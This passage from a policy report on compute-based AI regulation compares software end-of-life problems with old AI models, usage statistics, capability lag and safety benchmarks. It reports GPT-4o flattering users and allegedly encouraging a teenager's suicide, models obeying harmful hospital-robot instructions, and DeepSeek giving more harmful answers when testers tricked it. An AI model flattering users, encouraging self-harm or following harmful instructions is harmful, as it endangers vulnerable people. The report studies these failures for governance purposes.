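|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 61.8 | 34.9 |
| October 2025 (support ends) | 41.7 | above 55 |
| August 2026 | 30.2 | 68.6 |
| September 2026 | 27.8 | 71.5 |
| October 2026 | 25.2 | 74.2 |

Windows 10's share at its deadline was thus more than twice what StatCounter had found for XP at XP's deadline. Over the following year, Windows 10 lost two fifths of that share. At the same rate, it would still have about 15 percent in October 2027.

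These are estimates, since Microsoft does not publish exact numbers (Windows Latest, 2026). StatCounter measures visits to a sample of websites, so heavily used computers count for more than rarely used ones. Companies have moved off Windows 10 faster than the general figures indicate. *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026) reported that Windows 10's share among the customers of Lansweeper, which sells software for tracking companies' devices, fell from about half in mid-2025 to 16.9 percent in July 2026.

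Only 2.8 percent of those remaining Windows 10 machines failed the hardware requirements, or about one in 200 of all the Windows computers in the data. In health care, 23 percent of machines still ran Windows 10, but nearly all could have run Windows 11. By 2026, hardware explained little of the delay at these companies. Hardware probably still matters more at home, where ControlUp had found twice the share of unsuitable PCs and where households rarely have an equipment budget.

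Libeer also counted known, unpatched security flaws and found an average of 1,903 on Windows 10 machines and 652 on Windows 11 machines. Lansweeper has an interest in alarming its customers, and most of these flaws will never be used against anyone. But attackers are known to have exploited 2.4 percent of the flaws on Windows 10, or about 46 per machine.

Microsoft relaxed the Windows 10 deadline in steps. It first offered consumers one more year of security updates for $30, then added free ways to get them in June 2025. On June 25, 2026, while a memory shortage was making new PCs more expensive, it added a second year, extending the program to October 12, 2027. It announced the change in an editor's note under an old blog post (Bissett, 2026, *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*). According to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, people can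 enroll for free if they sync their settings with the company, or they can redeem 1,000 points from its rewards program or pay $30.

Businesses have to pay for extended security updates to Windows 10, and the price doubles each year. The second year costs $122 per device, or $183 for a company that skipped the first and has to buy both (Windows Forum's *Windows 10 ESU Year 2* (2026)), which puts the first year at $61. A hospital with a machine that is hard to replace can keep it secure for a while, but doing so indefinitely becomes expensive.

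These extensions protect only PCs whose owners sign up. On September 8, 2026, Microsoft released 966 fixes across its products, including two for flaws that attackers were already using. Among Windows 10 PCs, only those in the program got the fixes that applied to them. Just 14 percent of Windows 10 devices have the extended updates, according to ThreatCluster's *Windows 10 Devices Face Heightened Security Risks with High CVE Count*, an automated news summary that does not make clear which devices it counted.

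An extension might also slow the move to the newer system by making it safer to wait, but the figures do not clearly show this. Windows 10's decline had stalled by March 2026, three months before the second free year was offered, and it resumed in September, after the offer. But nobody can observe how fast people would have moved if Microsoft had kept to its original date.

### Export-grade encryption

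Weak encryption is a rarer case, in which a government rule created the inferior class of product and the products outlived the rule. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, separately from its limits on computers. A company that wanted to sell software abroad without special permission generally had to limit the secret keys that scramble data to 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values:

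2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38

By 1995, a university's computers could try a trillion keys, but trying every 128-bit key, the length available to American customers, is still impossible. The rules also limited the public keys that two computers use to set up a connection, typically to 512 bits. Researchers first broke a 512-bit key of this type in 1999.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, published a version with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everybody else. A bank's website had to work with both, so the engineers who wrote SSL, the standard for secure web connections, included "export-grade" options, which a server would use when a visitor's browser supported nothing stronger. SSL's successor, TLS, kept these options.

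The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. In 2006 a new version of TLS prohibited the export-grade options, but servers kept supporting older versions so that old browsers could connect, and many left the weak options on. Administrators had little reason to look for them, because modern browsers did not normally request weak encryption and everything appeared to work.

In March 2015 a team from the French institute Inria, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA announced FREAK, a way to exploit leftover support for weak encryption even when a website visitor had a current browser. In May, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) described Logjam, which affected a different method of agreeing on keys. In both cases, the weak option was dangerous as long as it was available, even if it was not ordinarily used.

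Researchers at the University of Michigan measured how many web servers still accepted export-grade encryption. They used ZMap, a program that can contact nearly every address on the older and larger part of the internet from one computer in under an hour, to find the addresses where a web server answered. A second program then tried to connect to each server, offering only export-grade encryption. A server accepted only if it still supported that encryption. The researchers ran the same check on the million most popular websites in a public ranking by the company Alexa. The table gives the percentage that accepted.

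| Servers with secure connections | FREAK, March 3, 2015 | FREAK, after the announcement | Logjam, May 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| All | 26.3 | 11.8 | not given |

More than a third of the trusted servers still accepted encryption that the government had required of exporters fifteen years earlier. A year later, in March 2016, another group found that a third of all secure web servers were exposed to DROWN, an attack that relied partly on the same export-grade options and on a 1995 version of SSL. Both figures count servers at risk, and the researchers who found FREAK and Logjam knew of no criminals who had used either attack, so the scans show how long the weak options lasted but not how much harm they did.

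The second column of the table shows how quickly different owners reacted. The share fell by more than four fifths among trusted servers, probably because a few large hosting companies, such as Akamai, ran many of them and could change them all at once. It hardly changed among the popular domains, which belonged to many separate owners.

### Longer support, forced removal and automatic updates

Browser makers ended the danger faster than website owners did. Apple and Microsoft fixed their software against FREAK within about a week of the announcement. After Logjam, the makers of the main browsers blocked connections that used short keys of the affected type. Both sides of a secure connection must accept the encryption it uses, so a browser that refuses the weak option protects its user even if the website still allows it. Owners of outdated sites had to fix them or lose visitors.

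In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla used this power without waiting for an emergency, jointly announcing that their browsers would drop the first two versions of TLS in 2020. By then only about 1 percent of Firefox's secure connections used those versions, so few people would be affected. But Mozilla switched them back on for a while in the spring of 2020, because some government sites with COVID-19 information still needed them. Forced removal works best when few people still use the old technology, and it is harder when they use it for something important.

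Automatic updates address the problem WannaCry exposed, where a fix exists but the owner has not installed it. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, used Google's server logs to measure how quickly people moved to new browser versions. Three weeks after a release, 97 percent of Chrome's users had it, compared with 85 percent for Firefox, 53 percent for Safari and 24 percent for Opera. Chrome updated itself without asking, while the others needed varying amounts of user action. The browsers' users may have differed in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the update method.

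WannaCry hardly affected Windows 10, which installs updates by default and already had about a third of the market. This is weaker evidence for automatic updates than it seems, because the version of the exploit that WannaCry used did not work on Windows 10. The system would have escaped most infections even without the updates.

Longer support has had the most modest results. It protects people who enroll while they prepare to move, but does not make them move. Governments have nevertheless begun to require it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, will require manufacturers of most software and connected devices to fix security flaws for at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. The AI laws described earlier set no minimum support period for models.

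### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer can use all these remedies on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers. It can correct the model, add a filter for dangerous requests, or move every user to a new version on the same day, without users installing anything. It can also shut an old model down, as developers regularly do. Hosting companies were in a similar position when they removed export-grade encryption from thousands of servers at once. A customer who has built a product around the old version may object, and the developer must then choose, as Microsoft did, between enforcing the shutdown date and extending it.

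The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but downloaded copies don't update automatically. Each user decides whether to replace the old one, and models that others have fine-tuned from it need their own corrections. Instead of supporting a model for a set period, developers usually release a successor and hope people switch.

The closest equivalents to browser makers are model-sharing sites, which can stop offering an old model for download, and cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers, which can withdraw it. Most people who use such a model through an app would then move to something else, much as visitors to old websites did. But unlike a secure connection, a model doesn't need a second party, so anyone who has the file and a powerful enough computer can still run it offline.

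Whether an update reduces harm also depends on the user's motives. The owners of unpatched Windows 7 machines were WannaCry's victims and would have welcomed the fix. Someone who wants an AI model's help with a cyberattack, however, will keep the version with the weakest safeguards. Updates and withdrawals can therefore reduce everyday harm from old open-weight models, but they cannot take a dangerous ability away from someone determined to keep it. Checks for such abilities have to happen before the developer publishes the parameters, and the laws require those checks only above the compute line.

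## Which AI models people use

The strictest tier of safety rules can miss more everyday harm as more people use models that fall below it. Critics of compute thresholds often assume that cheap or older models account for most AI use. Nobody counts all uses of AI, so checking this assumption requires combining partial measures, mainly downloads, text processed, numbers of users and spending. These measures lead to very different conclusions about which models people use most.

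### Downloads

The best record of open-weight models comes from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on the site between June 2020 and August 2025. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters. The mean was 20.8 billion because a minority of users downloaded very large models. To reach even the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a developer would have to train a model of the median size on more than 41 trillion tokens, almost three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on.

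In more recent figures, small and old models make up an even larger share of downloads. Models under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads and models above 100 billion parameters for 1 percent, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's own report of August 2026. Of the 25 most downloaded models, 13 date from 2022 and none from 2026. But many of these are not chatbots. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns sentences into lists of numbers that a search program can compare, but it can't hold a conversation or write code.

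*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) avoids this problem by tracking only about 1,500 language models that generate text. Models under 10 billion parameters still had about 75 percent of the downloads. Among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the most downloaded as of May 2026 was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 from July 2024, with 152 million downloads. These totals are cumulative, so they favor models that have been available longer.

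Downloads can also be automated. Programmers often set up tests that run whenever they change their code, and each run may download a small model. Longpre and colleagues therefore count one download per user per day, and their main rankings include only downloads from a model's first year. These limits remove much of the automated traffic, but the first-year limit means the rankings cannot show whether people still use old models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that small models lead partly because there are more of them. A typical leading model of 1 to 9 billion parameters has only about four times as many downloads as one above 100 billion.

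Download counts understate the use of large models, because a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers who don't appear in the count.

Each country's share of downloads also depends on how they are counted. Longpre and colleagues ranked models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and found that Chinese developers had 17 percent of downloads and American developers 16 percent. In Lambert and Brand's cumulative count to March 2026, Chinese developers had about 56 percent, American developers 36 percent and European developers 8 percent. Lambert and Brand's count is later and covers only language models from established developers. Longpre and colleagues credit downloads to whoever uploaded the file, so if a volunteer compresses one of Alibaba's Qwen models to fit on a laptop, downloads of that version are credited to the volunteer instead of Alibaba.

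### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers use hundreds of models, open and closed, through one account, and it records how many tokens each model reads and writes. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion of these tokens. Closed models from outside China averaged 70 percent of weekly use over the year to November 2025, while the share of open-weight models rose to about a third by the end of that period.

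Among open-weight models on OpenRouter, those under 15 billion parameters were losing share to larger ones, though download counts suggest the opposite. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, questions this finding and notes that developers design models of this size to run efficiently. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop doesn't need OpenRouter, so the platform's data probably understates how much these models are used.

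Cheap Chinese models have since come to lead the ranking. In the week to December 6, 2026, seven of the ten most used models were Chinese, and they processed 57.6 percent of all tokens on the platform, according to 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026). The three American models in the top ten processed about 9 percent. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash together processed 42 percent.

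Counting requests instead of tokens changes the result. In the same week, four American companies received 46.9 percent of text requests and four Chinese companies received 43.9 percent, with DeepSeek at 30.6 percent. The groups aren't identical, because one count ranks models and the other ranks companies, but most of the difference comes from long requests. The platform handled 235 trillion tokens in 8.16 billion requests, or about 29,000 tokens per request. Most of the volume comes from agents, which are programs that call a model many times to finish one task and reread their earlier work at each step. Agents sent 79 percent of tokens by November 2026, up from 19 percent in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Programming already made up more than half of all tokens in late 2025.

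Older models tend to get less use on OpenRouter. By early December, the leading version of V4.1 Flash, whose name suggests a release date of October 17, had been first for seven weeks. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* for early September, a July version of V4 Flash processed two and a half times as many tokens as the April version. However, Aubakirova and colleagues found that many of the people who adopted OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini at its release in July 2024 kept using it, while later adopters soon stopped.

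OpenRouter warns that its rankings leave out what customers buy directly from developers, and this omission used to be very large. In October 2025, Google said its own products processed more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or roughly 300 trillion a week. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion a week that December. By late November 2026 it had reached 250 trillion a week, so it is no longer a niche service. But its customers still choose their models and compare prices, which most people who use AI never do. Some of the volume is also free, since two of the ten leading models in September were free versions.

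### Users and the models they get by default

The largest user counts come from consumer apps. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Both figures count people who opened an app, and neither company says how many of those users' requests went to each model.

The app's default setting largely determines which model people use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length, and it moved people who had reached their usage limit to smaller "mini" versions. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Most free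 users therefore still got only the fast model on a typical day. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped the automatic switching for free users and made the fast model their default.

An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose an app sends nine requests out of ten to a small model below the line and the tenth to a large model above it. A request to the large model uses five times as many tokens, and each token costs ten times as much. The below-line model's share is then:

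requests: 9 / (9 + 1) = 90 percent

tokens: 9 / (9 + 5) = 64 percent

spending: 9 / (9 + 50) = 15 percent

A critic of compute thresholds could correctly cite the first figure and a defender the last, even for the same app. The company's published user count would be consistent with either figure.

A fast model isn't necessarily below the compute threshold. OpenAI doesn't publish the training compute of its models, so outsiders can tell that most people use the lighter model but not which tier it is in.

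### What businesses pay for

Measuring use by spending tends to give expensive models more weight. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier work in which closed models had 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. If both figures describe the same market, closed models brought in almost five times as much revenue per unit of use as open models.

Closed models are also well ahead in surveys of companies. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (December 2025). Open-weight models accounted for 11 percent of the companies' language model use, down from 19 percent a year earlier, and Chinese open-weight models for about 1 percent. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 percent over roughly the same year. Large American companies have reasons to avoid Chinese suppliers that individual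 programmers elsewhere may not share. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, which came first in its survey. The results also predate the surge in cheap Chinese models in 2026.

In an earlier Menlo survey, from mid-2025, two thirds of technical staff said they had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier over the previous year. Another 11 percent had changed supplier, and 23 percent had changed nothing, so they were still using older models.

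### Falling prices

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

The rate depends heavily on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI analysis that found yearly falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, and another study that found a 24.5-fold fall on one set of mathematics problems but only a 3.2-fold fall on another.

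These are costs of running a model, whereas the sixfold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues estimated concerns training compute. The two are connected because a model that uses fewer parameters for each token is cheaper to run and takes less compute to train on the same text. But prices can also fall without any change in training compute, for example because sellers compete.

It is less clear that lower prices draw people to weaker models. Among models on OpenRouter in 2025, those priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and still processed about one and a half times as many tokens. Comparing different models understates the effect of price, since the expensive ones were generally better, and it is little help in predicting how use would change if the same model became cheaper.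 Companies can also spend the savings from lower prices on better models. Cheap "Flash" models hold most of the top places in the 2026 rankings, which suggests that price now matters more, at least for agents that use tens of thousands of tokens at a time.

### DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family are the best evidence that cheap open-weight models can spread quickly. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models accounted for as little as 1.2 percent of weekly tokens on OpenRouter. A year later, their weekly share had peaked at nearly 30 percent.

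Qwen spread mainly through small models that other developers build on. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million Qwen downloads by March 2026, almost twice as many as for Llama. In February 2026, 69 percent of new adaptations of the models they track were based on Qwen. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about 2.05 billion downloads in 2026 by mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. Alibaba's own figure is more than 3 billion. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes it as six months of downloads, while CCPIT describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms. In either case, it isn't comparable with the Hugging Face figures for Google and Meta.

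DeepSeek releases fewer and larger models. It had 47 percent of downloads among models above 250 billion parameters. Its share of OpenRouter's tokens is far larger than its share of downloads overall.

Both companies publish enough about many of their models to estimate training compute with the usual formula:

| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
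|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | up to 18 trillion | 5 × 10^22 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | about 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73 billion | up to 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | more than 32 trillion | at least 9.4 × 10^24 |

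All of these are far below the American threshold of 10^26. The smallest is also below the EU's indicative figure for a general-purpose model, so its provider may have no duties under that part of the AI Act. The others are between the EU's two thresholds.

The uncertainty doesn't matter for most of them. V4 Flash would need four times the estimated compute to reach the 10^25 line, and V4.1 Flash is probably below it too unless DeepSeek greatly enlarged the model or trained it for much longer. V4 Pro could be on either side, because the estimate covers only the main training run and the model would cross the line if the other computing that the EU counts added 6 percent. Qwen2.5-72B has a margin of about 27 percent. Outsiders can't make this estimate for Alibaba's closed models, such as Qwen3-Max, because Alibaba doesn't publish how many of their parameters are active.

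At least one popular open-weight model is above the EU compute threshold. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which had 20.6 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 108 million for Qwen3-0.6B.

### GPT-4o, the model users would not give up

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the standard model in ChatGPT. It was warm and talkative, sometimes excessively. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update within days of releasing it because the update made the model flatter people and agree with almost anything they said.

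On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app. Thousands of users complained. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend or partner. The next day, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, announced that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged his suicidal thinking over several months, given him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four over suicides and three on behalf of people who said the chatbot had driven them into delusions or breakdowns. The plaintiffs accused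 OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market with too little safety testing, despite internal warnings about its flattery.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. The percentage understates demand because free users could not choose the model. Business and school customers kept it inside custom chatbots until April 3. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its date.

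GPT-4o shows that an old model can keep devoted users after a better one arrives, and that those who remain may be unusually attached to it or vulnerable. It doesn't show that old models dominate overall use, and it is weak evidence against the compute line. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-4o's training compute, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would put it above the EU line and below the American one, but the harms alleged in the lawsuits fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk regardless of compute. California's law on companion chatbots, which requires a procedure for suicidal users, is much more relevant to those harms.

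### Where the premise holds

Small, cheap models dominate downloads. Cheap models have also processed the most tokens on OpenRouter since the autumn of 2026, and the most used of them is probably below both the EU and American regulatory thresholds. The premise that widely used models fall outside the regulated tier fails when use is measured by revenue or surveys of businesses, because most of the money and most corporate use still go to closed models, including the most expensive ones. Requests on OpenRouter are split almost evenly between models from American and Chinese companies, but this doesn't show how they are split between large and small models.

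The claim about older models is much weaker. It holds for raw downloads, but search tools and automated tests account for much of that traffic. The leading models on OpenRouter are usually a few months old at most, and developers can retire old hosted models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Nobody outside the companies that run consumer AI apps can say which models handle the billions of requests people make through them. Regulators would need to know what share of requests each app sends to each model and how much compute was used to train that model. The companies have these figures but don't publish them.

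## What cheaper and older models can do in tests

If models below the compute line can do little harm, their popularity matters less. Regulators who set such a line assume that models below it are less dangerous than models above it, and researchers can test this by giving both groups the same tasks.

### Small models and the cost of a scam

In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organization RAND, Puri (2026) argues that rules aimed at high-compute models leave serious security gaps. Puri collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Each model's score was its average on six tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. For each date and target score, Puri took the models that had reached the target and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. For a target of 35 percent,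 that size fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52 percent. The year probably ended around May 2025, when Puri opened the web pages cited in the paper.

Size here means the number of parameters, not training compute. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 80 billion parameters on 3.6 trillion tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters didn't necessarily take a tenth of the compute to train.

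Puri also estimated how much computing a criminal would need for a disinformation campaign, a targeted email scam, a voice-cloning fraud or a set of deepfakes. Puri started from real cases, such as the 50,000 to 100,000 automated posts about Brexit, split each into text, images and sound, and measured the computing needed to make them on an older Nvidia data center chip. Ten of those chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for every campaign. A typical biomedical experiment at a university needs more computing, so a government could hardly restrict computing enough to block the campaigns without also blocking ordinary research.

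These figures measure whether a criminal could afford the campaign, not whether it would work. Puri assumed models with under 30 billion parameters and concedes that nobody has fully proved they are good enough. There is some evidence that they are, since models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group in one experiment Puri cites. But a fraud also needs victims, accounts and a way to collect the money. Because the Brexit posts predate modern language models, the important question is how much a model adds to what people could already do, which the cost of computing doesn't show.

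### How quickly the leaders' abilities spread

Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by several months. Epoch AI (2026) took the best open-weight model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The average delay was four months, or six months if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. Scores came from Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

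The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found a longer delay for DeepSeek V4 Pro, placing it about eight months behind and level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). The tests in DeepSeek's own report made it look about two months behind. The size of the gap depends on the tests used. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78. Epoch says its own figure may be too short because developers can tune a model to public tests. It may also be too short because closed developers don't always release their best models.

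The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported similar results for that Chinese model, which was released in June.

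Models small enough for a home computer are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found models that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 and matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the real lag may be longer.

| Measurement | Models and subject | Months behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
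| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models for one gaming card, general ability | 6 to 12 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |

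### Open-weight models on both sides of the line

DeepSeek V4 Pro is even closer to the EU line than the earlier estimate suggested. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, gives 33 trillion training tokens, which puts the main run 3 percent below the line. By Epoch's estimates, R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, took about a fifth more compute than V3. If V4 Pro's later training added more than about 3 percent to the compute of its main run, the model is above the line.

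Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is probably above the EU line too. It uses 104.2 billion parameters for each token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, so it would cross that line with 16 trillion training tokens, half as many as V4 Pro had. It would need 160 trillion to reach the American line.

Other open-weight models are clearly below both lines and still perform well. The table gives Epoch's estimates of training compute and its index scores.

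| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (base version) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

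Within six months of GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 roughly matched its test scores with about a tenth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 also matched xAI's Grok 4, which probably took more than 80 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The scores have margins of error of several points, and the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are guesses. But even if both guesses were five times too high, those two models would still be above the EU's compute threshold, and Kimi K2.5 is below it.

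Kimi K2.5 was not one of the leaders when it came out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both already on sale, scored more than 153. The comparison therefore shows that compute is a bad way to compare models from different dates, but not that a model below the line has led the field.

### Adding ability without a large training run

A developer can improve a small model by training it on a stronger model's answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond in Epoch's data. After DeepSeek trained it on worked solutions from R1, it scored 62 percent with the same number of parameters. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions reached about 60 percent with about 1,000 worked examples. Training on a billion tokens of examples would take 6 × (33 × 10^9) × 10^9, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model.

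A student model trained on a teacher model's answers may not learn what those answers don't show. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this kind of training as a possible reason K3 is weak at hacking.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model without a better one to copy. The developer sets problems with answers that a computer can check, lets the model try many times, and adjusts its parameters to make successful reasoning more likely. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model the same size as Qwen2.5-32B, scored 59 percent. On Epoch's index, the May 2025 version of R1 scored 9 points more than the base version of DeepSeek-V3, slightly more than the average gap between open and closed models in 2026. Some of that gain comes from ordinary instruction training and from the longer answers that reasoning models write.

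Longer answers use more inference compute. Users can add still more by having the model try a problem many times and keeping the best result.

### Ord's argument about inference compute

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that inference compute could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He uses a rule of thumb, in which each quantity counts powers of ten:

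effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, would perform like one trained with almost 10^27 FLOP if it were given 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The equivalent training compute has an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which puts it well above the American threshold.

Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau, after which more inference compute adds nothing. Someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it, and researchers need substantial time to get past the plateau. The gains are largest on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

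The plateau protects less against old open-weight models than against old hosted ones, because anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further to use more inference compute, as happened with Qwen2.5-32B.

Cost is another limit. If an answer normally costs one cent, it costs $100 with 10,000 times the computing. Ord concludes that open-weight models could become less dangerous if their abilities depend on inference, because each user has to pay for it. The expense would deter mass use more than it would deter an attacker with one valuable target. This limit may also be temporary. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch estimated, the $100 answer will cost about 60 cents after two years.

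Ord proposes that the strict tier cover every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model above a smaller amount, such as 10^24, whose later training lets it benefit from a lot of inference compute. He doesn't add inference compute to the total, because the same model would then be in or out of the tier depending on how somebody used it. Ord admits that the two-part rule is more complicated and has fewer clear boundaries. It would also cover a lot of models. Qwen3-8B took about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and was trained in long reasoning, so a model that runs on a good laptop would be in the same tier as the largest ones.

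### Refusals, false answers and harmful advice

Newer models usually do better than older ones on everyday harms. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models by putting each in charge of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving a patient somebody else's medicine. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the responses violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

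The median violation rate was 23.7 percent for closed models and 72.8 percent for open-weight ones. The worst closed model was a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 93.3 percent. Among open-weight models, newer and larger models violated the principles less, and release date and size each had an independent effect. Most models carried out harmless versions of the same instructions, so the safer models were not simply refusing everything.

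Companies that build on a cheap model may find its violations hard to fix. When Nakao and Takemoto told the 17 worst models to behave responsibly, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. Only 7 of the 14 models with extra medical training did better than the originals.

A model's results on one kind of harm are a poor guide to its results on another. Meta's Llama family did worst in the robot test, with an average violation rate of 81 percent. But in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama models produced harmful text in fewer than 0.12 percent of cases on ToxiGen, a test about demographic groups. Behavior in that study differed more between families than between generations of one family, which suggests the developer's safety training matters more than size.

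Comparisons of strong models also suggest that how safely a model responds depends partly on its developer. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models almost never gave harmful responses to direct requests, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave them in 0.33 percent of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 11.67 percent. When the testers tried to trick the models, the DeepSeek model's rate rose to 45.33 percent.

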